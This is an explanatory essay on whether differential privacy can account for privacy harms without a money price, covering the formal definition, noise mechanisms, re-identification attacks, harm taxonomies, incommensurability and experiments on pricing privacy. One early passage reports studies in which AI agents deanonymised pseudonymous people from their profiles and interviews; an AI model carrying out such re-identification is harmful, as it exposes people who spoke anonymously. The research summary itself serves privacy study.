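# Can differential privacy capture privacy harms that have no price in money?

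## What does differential privacy promise?

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on the procedures that turn personal records into published statistics. A procedure meets the condition if adding or removing any one person's record would change the probability of each possible output only slightly. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006, and the US Census Bureau, Apple and Google have all used it. In practice, it nearly always means adding random noise. For example, a hospital that has treated 212 people for a disease might publish 209 or 214, which reveals very little about any one patient.

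Differential privacy is a condition on probabilities. People who worry about their privacy mostly worry about who knows what about them, what those people will do with the information, and how it feels to be known. Some of the resulting harms are financial, such as a higher insurance premium, but no sum of money seems to match others. Whether differential privacy can capture those other harms depends on exactly what the condition requires.

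### Why removing names was not enough

The older method was to delete names and addresses and release the rest. In the late 1990s the agency that insured Massachusetts state employees did this with their hospital records, and Governor William Weld reassured the public about patients' privacy. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, obtained the voter roll for a small fee and found that only one hospital record matched Weld's sex, ZIP code and date of birth. She then mailed the governor a copy of his medical records, as Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018) recount in *Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-specialists. Sweeney estimated that those three facts single out about 87% of the US population.

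Language models have made re-identification easier than it was when Sweeney did it with a voter roll. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access and some pseudonymous profiles and conversations. The agent identified the people behind them with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested fifteen model configurations on 822 synthetic interviews built from the public traces of real people. The best five named the right person a little under half the time. Masking the names of people, places and organisations helped little, since at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of a sample of the identifiable transcripts. Those 822 people were easier to find than most because they had introduced themselves on Reddit with links to their own pages. In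 1,250 real interviews, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches (3.4%), though even that rate is too high for people who spoke on condition of anonymity.

Publishing only totals, without individual records, can still reveal information about one person. Nissim and colleagues imagine two professors with access to the same student database. In March, one writes that 202 of the 3,005 freshmen come from families earning over $350,000. In April, the other writes that 201 of 3,004 do. Anyone who knows that John was the one student who left in between can compare the figures and infer that his family earns over $350,000.

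With enough published totals, an attacker can reconstruct individual records. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 of the 180 sets of tables that the Census Bureau had published to reconstruct records of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. For 70% of census blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could verify from the published tables alone that every record matched the Bureau's confidential file, in which the Bureau had already swapped some households between places. Abowd and colleagues also checked people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common on their block, where guessing does badly. For 3.4 million of them, in the perfectly reconstructed blocks, the attack inferred the actual census answer with 95% accuracy. This is evidence against some critics' view that such reconstructions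 are no better than guessing.

### A woman and a counselling service

Suppose a woman tells a counselling service about past abuse that she has told nobody else about. At the end of the year, the service publishes how many of its clients were abused as children, how many were abused by a partner, and how many still see the person who abused them. Funders and health authorities have good reasons to want these numbers. To guard against subtraction attacks, the service makes the counts differentially private.

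If someone works out from the report what she said, her former partner might come looking for her, or her employer might find a reason to fire her. Her mother might also find out and see her differently. She would no longer control who knows, and she might feel exposed even among people who have never heard of the report. She could put a figure on the lost wages, but it is hard to name a sum that would make up for the other harms. Some of them could begin well before publication, when she learns that her history has become a row in a table. The question is which of these losses the mathematical guarantee limits, and whether a better definition could cover the others.

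The case is close to a real one from December 2022, when IOM, the United Nations' migration agency, released a differentially private dataset. The data came from the case files of more than 17,000 trafficking victims and their accounts of more than 37,000 perpetrators. Microsoft, which built the software, said the first danger was that traffickers could recognise their victims in the data. It also listed stigma and renewed trauma.

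### The definition

Let x be the service's dataset with the woman's record in it, and y the same dataset without it. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, the field's standard textbook, call a mechanism M (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of datasets x and y that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs.

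The mechanism M is the randomised procedure that turns a dataset into something publishable, and M(x) is its output when the service runs it on x. S can be any set of outputs that someone might worry about, such as "the published count is above 40" or all the reports that would convince her former partner that she had talked. Pr is the probability over the mechanism's random choices alone, with the data held fixed. The definition makes no assumption about what an attacker knows or can compute. The two probabilities can differ by at most a factor of e^ε, where e ≈ 2.718, so a smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. Since x and y are interchangeable, her record can neither raise nor lower the probability of an output by more than that factor.

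The last term, δ (delta), is an extra allowance that has to be tiny. A service with 1,000 clients could pick one of them at random and publish her whole file. That procedure satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/1,000, because each client has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being picked. Dwork and Roth call values of δ around one over the size of the dataset "very dangerous" for this reason. *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025) reports a common heuristic of keeping δ below one over the square of that size, which is one in a million here.

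The service needs the randomness. If a procedure without randomness gives different answers on two datasets, then changing one dataset into the other a record at a time must change the answer at some step. An attacker who knows all the other records at that step can work out the remaining one from the answer.

The noise added to counts usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Suppose 41 other clients reported abuse by a partner, so the true count is 42 with the woman and 41 without her. The probability of publishing a number z is proportional to e^(−ε·|z − true count|). Changing the true count by one changes that exponent by at most ε, so it changes the probability by a factor of at most e^ε, as differential privacy requires. The average size of the noise is 1/ε regardless of the number of clients, so the published count is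 off by an average of one client at ε = 1 and ten at ε = 0.1. An error of ten is negligible for a national census but serious for a service with sixty clients. If the service publishes several counts and the woman might appear in all of them, the noise on each must grow in proportion to the number of counts to keep the same overall ε.

### Two coins

Randomised response, a survey technique that social scientists developed for asking about embarrassing or illegal behaviour, meets the definition and needs only a coin. The service asks each client whether a partner has ever hurt her. She flips a fair coin where nobody else can see it. If it lands tails, she tells the truth. If it lands heads, she flips again and answers "Yes" for heads and "No" for tails, whatever the truth is.

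If the truth is yes, she answers "Yes" when the first coin lands tails (probability 1/2) or when both land heads (1/4), which makes 3/4. If the truth is no, she answers "Yes" only when both land heads, so 1/4. For the answer "No" the two figures swap. Either answer is therefore at most three times as likely under one truth as under the other. Setting e^ε = 3 gives ε = ln 3, about 1.1, with δ = 0. (The comparison here is between two possible truths about one person, rather than between her record's presence and its absence.)

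The service can still estimate p, the true share of clients whose partner hurt them, because the expected share of "Yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 350 out of 1,000 clients say "Yes", p is about 0.2, or about 200 women, but the service cannot tell which women they are.

The woman can plausibly deny being one of them, but her "Yes" is still some evidence that she is. Someone who thought the chance was 10% before seeing her answer should now think it is 25%.

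### How much ε allows

For any ε, when δ = 0, seeing the output can multiply an attacker's odds by at most e^ε. In the last column below, the attacker initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the woman's record is in the data.

| ε | e^ε | Highest the 10% suspicion can go |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 10.9% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 23.2% |
| 5 | 148 | 94.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.7% |

Nissim and colleagues advise thinking of ε as a small number, between about 1/1000 and 1. Organisations often use much larger values. Khavkin and Toch surveyed 140 deployments and found a median of 2.7 in commercial ones and 5.8 in governmental and non-profit ones, compared with 0.1 in academic papers. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, on the blog *Ted is writing things*, records ε = 12 for the trafficking dataset, which makes e^ε about 163,000.

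These are upper limits, which an attacker reaches only if the least favourable output occurs and he knows enough about the rest of the data to exploit it. Dwork and Roth point out that failing to meet a given ε can mean anything from a meaningless leak to the loss of the entire database. At ε = 12, the inequality alone therefore gives a trafficking victim in the IOM data very little assurance that no one can find her, though it does not show that anyone can.

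### After the first release

Once the counts are published, nothing anyone does with them can weaken the guarantee, provided they have no further access to the raw data. This property is called post-processing. To prove it, let f be whatever someone does to the output. Then "f(M(x)) lands in S" describes some set of outputs of M, and the inequality already covers every such set. The guarantee therefore holds against voter rolls, search engines and AI agents, including ones that nobody has built yet. Microsoft relied on the same property when it generated artificial case records from noisy counts of the real ones, with no additional privacy loss.

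When new results are released from the raw data, their ε's add up, and so do their δ's. A service that publishes monthly at ε = 0.5 reaches a total of ε = 6 by the end of the year, and e^6 is about 403. Any accurate use of the data leaks something, whatever the method, and differential privacy provides a way to keep track of the total.

The guarantee is also weaker for a group than for one person. If the woman's two sisters are clients too, and someone wants to know whether anything happened in that family, the relevant comparison removes all three records at once. For k people, ε becomes kε. At ε = 0.5, the three sisters together have an ε of 1.5, which is a factor of about 4.5, compared with about 1.6 for each alone. Any δ grows faster, to k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ.

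The same multiplication can apply to a single person if each record covers one event rather than everything about her. OpenDP's *The Local Model*, a page from a registry of deployments, gives the example of a taxi dataset in which a guarantee per trip hides whether any single trip took place but may still show roughly how often a passenger rides. If the counselling service protects each session at ε = 0.5 and the woman came ten times, her whole history has only the weaker guarantee of ε = 5.

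### Who sees the raw answers

In the central model, a curator, here the service, collects everyone's true data and adds noise before publishing. Clients have to trust the service to store their files safely and run the mechanism correctly. In the local model, noise is added to each person's data before it is sent, as with the two coins, so she doesn't need to trust the collector. Apple collects usage statistics from phones this way, with ε between 2 and 16 per user per day, according to Ted's list.

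The local model's added protection makes its estimates less accurate. With 1,000 clients and ε = ln 3, the two-coin estimate will typically miss the true number by about 27 women, while an estimate with Laplace noise in the central model will miss by about one. A counselling service could collect its statistics with coin flips, but a counsellor has to hear the truth to help a client, so the woman's case belongs to the central model.

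### The promise and the inequality

Dwork and Roth open their book with a curator's promise to a data subject: "You will not be affected, adversely or otherwise," by letting a study use your data, whatever other information is available.

The inequality compares the probabilities of outputs. It has no term for how the woman is affected, which depends on what people do with those outputs. Her former partner's reaction to the report is post-processing, so if he acts only on the report and on things he would have known anyway, the chance that he turns up at her door is at most e^ε times what it would have been without her record, plus δ. Dwork and Roth apply the same reasoning to her expected utility, whatever she values.

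"Not affected" is still too strong, even for consequences of that kind. The inequality guarantees only "almost as likely". Removing the "almost" would require ε = 0, but then the output could not depend on her record or, by the same reasoning, on anyone else's, and the counts would be worthless. Dwork was more careful in *Differential Privacy*, the 2006 paper that set out the relative guarantee, and wrote of a "nominally increased risk" from taking part. That is a fair description at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 12 it would need support from outside the inequality. Software vendors may go further than Dwork and Roth did. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that re-identification will be "impossible".

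Dwork proved in the same paper that no useful database can meet the older goal of letting outsiders learn nothing new about anyone. The guarantee therefore takes as its baseline what Nissim and colleagues call the opt-out scenario, in which only her record is missing. Readers would learn the same things about women like her from the counts in that scenario, much as a study linking smoking to cancer can raise a smoker's premiums whether or not that smoker took part.

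The comparison also begins only when the service runs M. By then the woman has told a counsellor her history, the counsellor has written it down, and an analyst has opened the file to count it. The inequality is the same whether y stands for a year in which she never called or one in which she told the counsellor everything and the analyst left out her row. If she minds that a stranger at the service has read her history, she will mind it as much at ε = 0.1 as at ε = 12.

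## What does it mean for a privacy harm to have no price?

If the woman's history gets out, she stands to lose several things. The American law professors Citron and Solove drew up a widely used list of such losses in *Privacy Harms* (2022) because US courts often dismiss privacy cases in which nobody has lost money or suffered a physical injury. The list has seven types of harm, each shown here with an example for a client of the counselling service.

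| Type of harm | What could happen to the woman |
|---|---|
| Physical | Her former partner finds her and attacks her |
| Economic | Her employer fires her |
| Reputational | People in her town think less of her |
| Psychological | She lies awake wondering who has read about her |
| Autonomy | She no longer controls who knows |
| Discrimination | A landlord turns her away because he doesn't want abuse victims as tenants |
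| Relationship | She and her mother stop speaking |

Citron and Solove divide autonomy harms into coercion, manipulation, failure to inform, thwarted expectations, lack of control and chilling effects (people holding back from what they would otherwise say or do). By "harm" they mean a setback that leaves someone worse off. They cite the philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose test was whether a person's interest is in a worse condition than it would have been without the invasion. Differential privacy makes a narrower comparison, because it removes only the woman's row from the table rather than the whole invasion.

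*The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (Calo, 2010) sorts nearly all privacy harms into two categories. A subjective harm is the unwanted perception of being observed, such as the anxiety or embarrassment of someone who believes that others are watching. An objective harm happens when others use information about a person against her in a way that she did not expect or could not refuse. Calo compares subjective harm to assault, which in law is the anticipation of a blow, and objective harm to battery, which is the blow itself. "Objective" here means outside the victim's mind, so her mother thinking less of her would count as an objective harm.

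Calo also suggests measuring a subjective harm by how much the person dislikes the observation and how much of it they perceive. In *De May v. Roberts*, a Michigan case from 1881, a doctor brought a friend along to a birth, and the woman in labour assumed he was a medical man. The friend saw little, but his presence was highly unwanted. Neither measure is in money, so a harm can be large or small without having a price.

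Calo treats loss of control as the source of both kinds of harm, not as a separate category. So in his view, if the woman loses control of her history but never notices, and nobody uses it against her, she has suffered no privacy harm. Citron and Solove count lack of control as a harm in its own right.

### What people report losing

Both schemes come from lawyers. Chapman, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Legal Lens*, tested how well the legal list fits ordinary experience by surveying 164 people in the United States in January 2025. Participants said which of sixteen kinds of privacy incident had happened to them. They then described up to three of these, chosen at random by the survey, and explained how each had caused discomfort or harm. In all, 151 people supplied 369 reports of real incidents. Two researchers sorted the reports by type of harm, sometimes putting one report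 under several types.

Only two reports (0.5%) described an economic harm, and one (0.3%) a physical harm. Autonomy harms appeared in 37%, psychological harms in 17%, reputational harms in 11% and relationship harms in 3%. The most common harm, found in half of the reports, was missing from the legal list. Chapman and colleagues called it loss of psychological safety, which includes fear of what might still happen, lasting suspicion of technology and a general sense of being unsafe. A man who had stalked one participant 25 years earlier tricked the participant's grown children into giving him an address. The participant said this "sent me back decades into fear".

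These percentages do not measure how common each harm is in the population. The sample was not nationally representative, and because the survey picked incident types at random, a type that had happened to someone once was as likely to be picked as one that happened to them every day. Chapman and colleagues also say that legal scholars would probably count fewer of these experiences as harms. Some of the harms in the new category do involve money. People feared an economic loss in 8.9% of the reports, and in 5.1% they had spent time and effort on repairs such as changing passwords, which could be priced at an hourly rate. Even without those reports, fear and loss of control far outnumber the three cases of actual economic or physical harm.

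In some of the incidents, nobody meant any harm. A friend of one participant, trying to help, asked people on social media to pray about the participant's depression and anxiety. It is hard to say how much money would make up for that, or even whether money is the right kind of thing to offer.

### Four meanings of "no price"

The claim that a privacy harm has no price could mean any of four things: that nobody buys or sells what was lost, that people cannot value it consistently in money, that they think it wrong to value it in money, or that it and money have no common measure. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

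The lack of a market is weak evidence that a privacy harm has no price. A daughter cannot buy her mother's ignorance of her past, but accident insurers pay fixed sums for lost thumbs even though thumbs are not sold. The existence of a market would not settle the question either. Companies trade in phone numbers and browsing histories at prices that reflect what a buyer can earn from them, not what the person loses. Chang (2013) gives a starker example in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*: if values lack a common unit, the market price of nine months as a surrogate mother does not measure the value of a woman's right to control her own body.

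People may also price their privacy inconsistently. The woman might name one sum today and another next week, or demand far more to give up her secret than she would pay to keep it. Experiments on pricing privacy can test for this, but inconsistency would not prove that money is the wrong measure, because she might be bad at judging what her secret is worth to her.

A client who leaves the price box on a questionnaire blank may be offended by the question, rather than unsure of the answer or holding out for an enormous sum. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock observe that people asked to put a monetary value on their children, their friendships or their loyalty to their country find the question morally offensive as well as confusing. In experiments reported in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), people responded to trade-offs between money and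 "sacred" values with outrage and with moral cleansing, which is an effort to reaffirm their own commitment to the value. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, argue that sacred values can make decisions easier, because someone who rules out a trade on principle doesn't have to weigh the options.

However, according to *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003), people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as a routine one or as a tragic one, in which both sides are sacred. If the counselling service offered the woman $500 for permission to publish her file, she would probably be insulted. If it told her that more noise in the counts would protect her better but might hide how many women need a refuge, she might agree to a little more risk. Selling a secret and risking it to help other women are different acts, and she could reasonably object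 to one and accept the other, so her different responses need not mean that the taboo is only a matter of wording.

### Values without a common measure

The remaining claim is that money and what was lost have no common measure. This claim is about the values themselves rather than people's attitudes to them. Chang calls two values incommensurable if no single unit measures both, as a yardstick measures any two lengths. The idea goes back to Aristotle, and Kant made a similar distinction between things that have a price and things that have a dignity. We can still rank incommensurable values. The woman can be certain that her secret matters more than a cup of coffee without being able to say how many times more.

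Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, use "incommensurability" for something stronger, which Chang calls incomparability: neither option is better than the other, and they are not equally good. The usual argument for this is the small-improvement argument, which Andersson and Hsieh (2025) illustrate with a choice between careers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. To apply it to secrets, suppose the woman judges that $100,000 would be neither better nor worse than keeping her secret. If the two were equally good, then $100,100, which is better than $100,000, would have to be better than keeping the secret. If she judges that it isn't, then by her judgement keeping the secret is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to $100,000.

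Critics reply that one option may be better even though she can't tell which, or that "better" may be vague, as "bald" is, and her case is borderline. Chang thinks such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, as Mozart and Michelangelo might be in creativity. It makes little difference who is right for someone trying to compensate her, because either no exact sum clearly matches the secret, or one does and she can't find it.

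Raz explains why some values are incommensurable with money by imagining the offer of a large sum to leave one's spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thinks this indignation is part of being a spouse. He writes that the "belief in incommensurability is itself a qualification for having certain relations". Something similar seems true of confidences, since a counsellor who would name a price for her clients' secrets is not offering them confidentiality.

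Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, objects that this requires too much of friends and spouses. Someone who judges that a friendship is worth more than a dollar has compared the two, but she is surely still a friend. And someone who has never thought about the question couldn't discover, by answering it wrongly, that she never had any friends. These seem to me good objections to making a philosophical belief a condition of friendship, but they don't apply to the indignation.

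Elizabeth Anderson argues for incommensurability on different grounds. She holds that a comparison of overall value is neither true nor false if making it would serve no practical purpose. Anderson thinks that someone who could save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship would ask what she owes each of them, and would not add up the worth of each. Chang replies that people sometimes have to compare such goods, and can do so even if the goods have no property in common. Both have a point about the counselling service. A counsellor who gets a request for a client's file should think about what she owes the client. But when the service decides how accurate its published counts should be, it has to weigh accuracy against protection somehow, because more of one means less of the other.

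### Incommensurable is not infinite

Saying that a privacy harm has no price does not mean that privacy is infinitely valuable. If it were, even the smallest amount of privacy would outweigh any amount of money. Philosophers call this relation trumping. It ranks one good above the other, and Raz denies that companionship and money can be ranked. If companionship were more valuable than money, people who gave it up for money would be acting against reason, but Raz thinks they have only chosen a life without that kind of companionship.

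The psychologists' definition blurs this distinction. Tetlock and colleagues, quoted in Econlib's *Tetlock the Prophet*, define a sacred value as one that a community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance" that rules out comparison. But calling something infinitely valuable ranks it above everything else, which is a comparison.

It would also be absurd for privacy to trump everything else, because then the woman could never have told a counsellor anything, and the service could never publish a useful count. Even human life does not trump lesser goods in every choice. In Chang's example, an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on good meals, without misjudging the value of life.

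In Chang's own view, friendship and money are emphatically comparable, since a friend would refuse to sell the friendship, at least up to some very high sum, but would gladly pay to gain one. Secrets fit this pattern better than friendships do, because people do pay to keep their addresses out of directories, while buying a friend sounds like a confusion. So Raz's stronger claim probably fails for many secrets, since their owners rank them above ordinary sums of money, though this ranking does not imply that a common unit exists.

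### Does every choice reveal a price?

An economist might reply that people trade these things all the time, so they must have a price. The woman called the service even though files can leak. Suppose she valued the counselling at $2,000 and thought the risk of exposure was 1 in 10,000. Her call would then imply that she valued avoiding exposure at no more than $2,000 × 10,000, or $20 million. If she refused another bargain, that would set a lower limit, and with enough choices the economist could narrow the range to a figure.

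The method works only if the figure carries over from one choice to the next. Raz, in Chang's reconstruction of his argument, gives reasons to doubt that it does. Many people would move away from a friend for a better-paid job but would not take cash to end the friendship. Many accept higher wages for work that exposes them to carcinogens but would refuse a lump sum for the same exposure. The economist can answer that the meaning of the act is another good with its own price. But then each price depends on the whole situation, and the figure from the phone call is weak evidence of what it would cost her if the service sold her file.

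A choice is also hard to interpret without knowing why the person made it. Some of Chapman and colleagues' participants felt forced to hand over a phone number or a date of birth to use a website. Their choice shows that they wanted the account, and perhaps that they had no good alternative. If Raz is right that neither of two options has to be better, the woman could choose one today and the other tomorrow without making a mistake either time, so her choice would not reveal a ranking, let alone a price.

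The economist's reply does refute the view that privacy is infinitely valuable. A price can also be useful for planning. Aristotle denied that money measures all value, but hinted that it might serve well enough for practical purposes. The service could budget $50,000 per client for a breach without believing that $50,000 would make up for the harm.

A harm therefore lacks a price, in the sense that matters to its victim, if the sum she considers equivalent keeps changing or if she rejects any exchange for money. This is true even if philosophers never settle whether values are incommensurable.

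### The watcher nobody notices

Suppose an analyst at the service reads the woman's file out of curiosity. He tells nobody and never acts on what he read, and she never finds out. She has no distress to compensate and no expenses to repay. If she has a complaint at all, it may be that he wronged her by breaching a duty he owed her, which he can do without harming her, that is, without leaving her worse off.

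Calo separates the two in this way, and doubts that a hidden Peeping Tom does any privacy harm, even though he commits the classic privacy violation. Conversely, someone with paranoid schizophrenia who wrongly believes he is under surveillance suffers a privacy harm that nobody inflicted. Anita Allen, in *The Virtuous Spy*, finds spying morally troubling because it violates privacy norms and relies on secrecy, and neither reason depends on damage to the victim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy*, Judith Jarvis Thomson held that privacy rights are really rights of other kinds, including a right not to be looked at. Someone can violate that right without being seen. *What Peeping Tom Did Wrong* (2011) points to deceit and broken norms as well as harmful consequences, though it calls voyeurism only "something of a moral misdemeanor".

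Others would say that the analyst has harmed her. The philosopher Miriam Solomon (2010), answering a question about a man who spied on his flatmate in the shower, wrote that he was probably harming their relationship even if the flatmate never found out. The woman's relationship with the service might suffer in the same way, since she would go on trusting people who had betrayed her. By Feinberg's test, the analyst has also harmed her if she has an interest in controlling who knows her history, because he has set that interest back. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, whose 1890 essay launched the legal right to privacy in the United States, appealed both to peace of mind and to an "inviolate personality". The analyst has not disturbed her peace of mind, so he has harmed her only if he has set back some other interest of hers.

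Doyle (2009) argues in *Privacy and perfect voyeurism* that covert watching is neither harmful nor wrong if nobody ever discovers or publicises it, although watching that does come to light can do grave harm and deserves severe punishment. Jesper Ryberg defends a milder position about street cameras, described in Philosophy Now's *Surveillance Ethics*. He compares them to old Mrs Aremac, who spends her days watching passers-by from her third-floor window. He argues that she does them no harm and that people in a public place have no strong right to privacy. That reasoning does not extend to a counselling file, because its subject never put it on public view.

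Doyle's position does extend to it, with the awkward consequence that the analyst's conduct becomes less objectionable the better he hides it. For Allen, his secrecy is part of the wrong. Most people will side with Allen. Doyle knows this, and discusses the persistent intuition that perfect voyeurism is wrong even though it does no harm.

Powell (2025), in *Privacy*, argues that philosophers have relied too much on such intuitions. Thought experiments may help define the concept of privacy, but Powell thinks an account of the right to privacy should start from the values behind it: the capacity for relationships, autonomy, and non-domination (not living under someone else's unchecked power). These values favour a right to control one's privacy, which includes some claims to disclose information as well as the power to block access to it. When the woman told her counsellor about the abuse,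 she gave up some privacy but exercised her right. If her mother learned of it from someone else, the woman would also lose the chance to tell her mother herself.

*The right to privacy and the deep self* (Menges, 2024) offers a rival account, based on how information flows. Others violate a person's right to privacy if they make personal information about her flow in a way that does not express her deep self or that conflicts with it. On both accounts, the woman has a complaint against the analyst, even if she never learns what he did. The accounts may disagree about a service where any employee could open her file but nobody has. On Menges's account, nobody has violated her right yet, because no information has flowed. Powell's appeal to non-domination already gives her a reason to object, because her secret is safe only as long as the staff choose not to look.

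## What happens when people and courts try to price lost privacy?

The simplest way to find out what privacy is worth to people is to ask the most they would pay to keep something private (willingness to pay) or the least they would accept to give it up (willingness to accept). The second figure is somewhat larger for most goods, but for privacy the gap can be so wide that it is hard to say which figure, if either, is the value.

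### A gift card with a name on it

In *What is privacy worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein used real money to test how people value privacy. Their assistants offered women at a Pittsburgh shopping mall a Visa gift card for filling in a short survey, and 349 took part. The $12 cards linked the shopper's name to whatever she bought, while the $10 cards left her anonymous. Anonymity therefore cost everyone the same $2, but the shoppers came to the choice from different starting points.

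| The shopper's starting point | Share who ended up with the anonymous card |
|---|---|
| Holds the anonymous card, may swap | 52.1% |
| Holds neither, reads about the anonymous card first | 42.2% |
| Holds neither, reads about the identified card first | 26.7% |
| Holds the identified card, may swap | 9.7% |

More than half of the women who already had anonymity turned down $2 for it, while fewer than one in ten of those without it would pay $2 to get it. They had understood the question, because 95.7% of a control group took the anonymous card when it was also worth more. The effect of order, shown in the two middle rows, is less certain (p = 0.056). Some of the gap between the top and bottom rows may come from reluctance to bother with a swap, and Acquisti and colleagues accept that their figures include this reluctance.

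Under the crude assumption that each shopper valued anonymity at either $2 or nothing, it was worth an average of $1.04 to those who started with it and 19 cents to those who didn't. The ratio is about 5.5, compared with an average of 2.9 for ordinary private goods in an earlier review. Most people online are probably like the shoppers in the bottom row, who started without anonymity, because they assume that companies already have their data. Their failure to spend money on privacy is therefore poor evidence that they don't care about it.

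In a follow-up survey with imaginary cards, Acquisti and colleagues questioned 240 people in hospital cafeterias and offered some of them $4 for their anonymity instead of $2. The share of people with the untrackable card who said they would keep it was 60% for both offers. Further questions suggested why the larger offer made no difference. In most groups, many people valued anonymity at less than 25 cents and many others at more than $11, so almost nobody's answer was close to the average.

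Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, surveyed 2,416 Americans and found that the median person would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would want $80 a month to allow access to it. They call this gap a "superendowment effect" because the usual ratio is about two to one. They advise policymakers to give little or no weight to either figure unless someone has first dealt with people's biases and lack of information.

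Economists would expect some gap when the stakes are high, because people can pay only what they have but can demand any amount. The woman whose former partner might find her through the counselling service's report could reasonably demand a million dollars to accept that risk but have only a few hundred to spend on avoiding it. Limited money doesn't explain the gap at the shopping mall, where only $2 was at stake.

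### Changing the price list

Willingness to accept is also unstable by itself. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked 5,028 Facebook users for the lowest price at which they would sell five kinds of data, such as their posts or their list of friends. A computer had already drawn a price at random. If a lottery picked the participant and the drawn price was at least as high as the one she had named, she had to download the data, hand it over and take the drawn price. Under these rules it doesn't pay to exaggerate, because a higher demand can lose a sale but cannot raise the payment. (The drawn price never exceeded $95, so answers above that are only talk.)

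Before naming a figure, each participant said yes or no to each price on a list. Some saw prices from $0 to $50, and the others saw prices from $50 to $100. The lower list reduced valuations by 37% to 53%, depending on how very high answers were treated. Ticking "yes" in advance, so that people had to opt out of selling, reduced valuations by 14% to 22% compared with ticking "no". A company that buys data can choose both the list and the ticks, so it has a good deal of influence over what its customers say their privacy is worth.

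Participants could also answer that they would not share the data at any price, and they did so 18.3% of the time. The pattern of these refusals doesn't fit the infinite value that some psychologists attribute to sacred things. Only 3.7% of participants refused for all five kinds of data. They refused far more often for their friends and followers (31.7%) than for their survey answers (7%), and more often after the low price list (21.2%) than after the high one (15.5%). An infinite value should not depend on whether someone has just seen $20 or $70. Lin and Strulov-Shlain think the low prices may have provoked a backlash, or that people whose price was far above the top of the list may not have bothered to work out a number.

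### Noisy prices are still prices

An economist can accept all this and still argue that privacy has a price, even if estimates of it are noisy. People also ask more for a coffee mug they own than they would pay for one, even though mugs can be priced in money.

The Facebook experiment gives this reply some support. With every answer above $100 counted as $100, participants wanted an average of $77 for their list of friends and $49 for their survey answers. The difference was about as large when Lin and Strulov-Shlain looked only at the first question each person answered, so it didn't arise just from people staying consistent with their earlier guesses. Participants also asked for more when the request covered a longer stretch of their history, which would be unlikely if they had no idea what their data was worth to them.

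These answers are mostly consistent in how they rank privacy losses, but not in the amounts they assign. They can therefore show which of two losses people consider worse, but not whether either is worth more than a given sum. Asking more people would average out random error, but in the mall study the answer depended on whether the shopper started out with her privacy or had to buy it. A larger sample cannot settle which starting point is right, because somebody first has to decide whose information it is. That is easy for the counselling client, who told her history in confidence and was entitled to keep it private. The relevant figure is then what she would accept to give it up, which is also the figure with no upper limit.

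Some evidence suggests that money itself causes part of the trouble. Nielsen's *Taboo and Technology* describes an experiment by Yi-Shan Lee and Roberto Weber at the University of Zurich, who measured students' IQ and body fat and had them choose which results to reveal, and to how many fellow students. When students traded one disclosure against another, 63% made choices that fitted a single consistent ranking. When they traded disclosures against money, only 46% did. The 46% is hard to judge because rates in experiments on other kinds of choice range from 10% to 90%. Still, many of these students seem to have known which disclosure they would mind more, and to have become inconsistent only when they had to say how much more in francs.

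### Being known and being used

A privacy loss is instrumental if the harm comes from what others do with the information, and intrinsic if the harm is being known or watched at all. Among the shoppers who chose the anonymous card and explained why, most gave intrinsic reasons, such as not wanting anyone to link their name to their purchases, and only one mentioned safety.

Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, measured the two kinds of preference separately. Participants first answered a market-research survey on topics such as their age, income and children. They learned only afterwards that a smartwatch maker wanted their answers, and that each answer they agreed to share would raise their chance of winning a gift card by one percentage point. For one group, the reward was the same whatever the answers revealed, so any reluctance to share had to be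 intrinsic. For the other group, the company paid more to people who turned out to be rich or planning to buy a gadget, and less to everyone else. The difference between the groups measured the instrumental preference. Because everyone had answered the survey first, Lin also knew the answers that people refused to share.

Without payment, at most half of the first group would share any given item. A reward worth an average of 33 cents per item raised that proportion by about 20 percentage points for most items. Lin estimated that the intrinsic value of an item averaged between $0.14 (gender) and $2.37 (information about children). Some people valued their privacy much more than the average, so to get 97.5% of people to share an item, a company would have to pay each person between $2.19 for gender and $5.08 for shopping plans. The whole profile had an average value of $10.34, and getting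 97.5% of people to share it would cost $29.72 per person.

The second group seems to have understood the incentives. Likely buyers became more willing to reveal their shopping plans, and unlikely buyers became less willing. Lin estimates that participants were right on average about how much their answers would change their chances, though the margins of error are wide.

Whether a privacy loss is instrumental or intrinsic doesn't determine whether it has a price. The instrumental loss in this experiment was a smaller chance of winning a gift card, so it was in money from the start. But a visit from a violent former partner is also an instrumental loss, and nobody knows its price. Lin did put dollar figures on intrinsic losses, but they were small figures for dull facts, from members of a survey panel who had already typed in their answers for a university. We can infer very little from an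 average of 14 cents for gender about what people would want for revealing a history of abuse.

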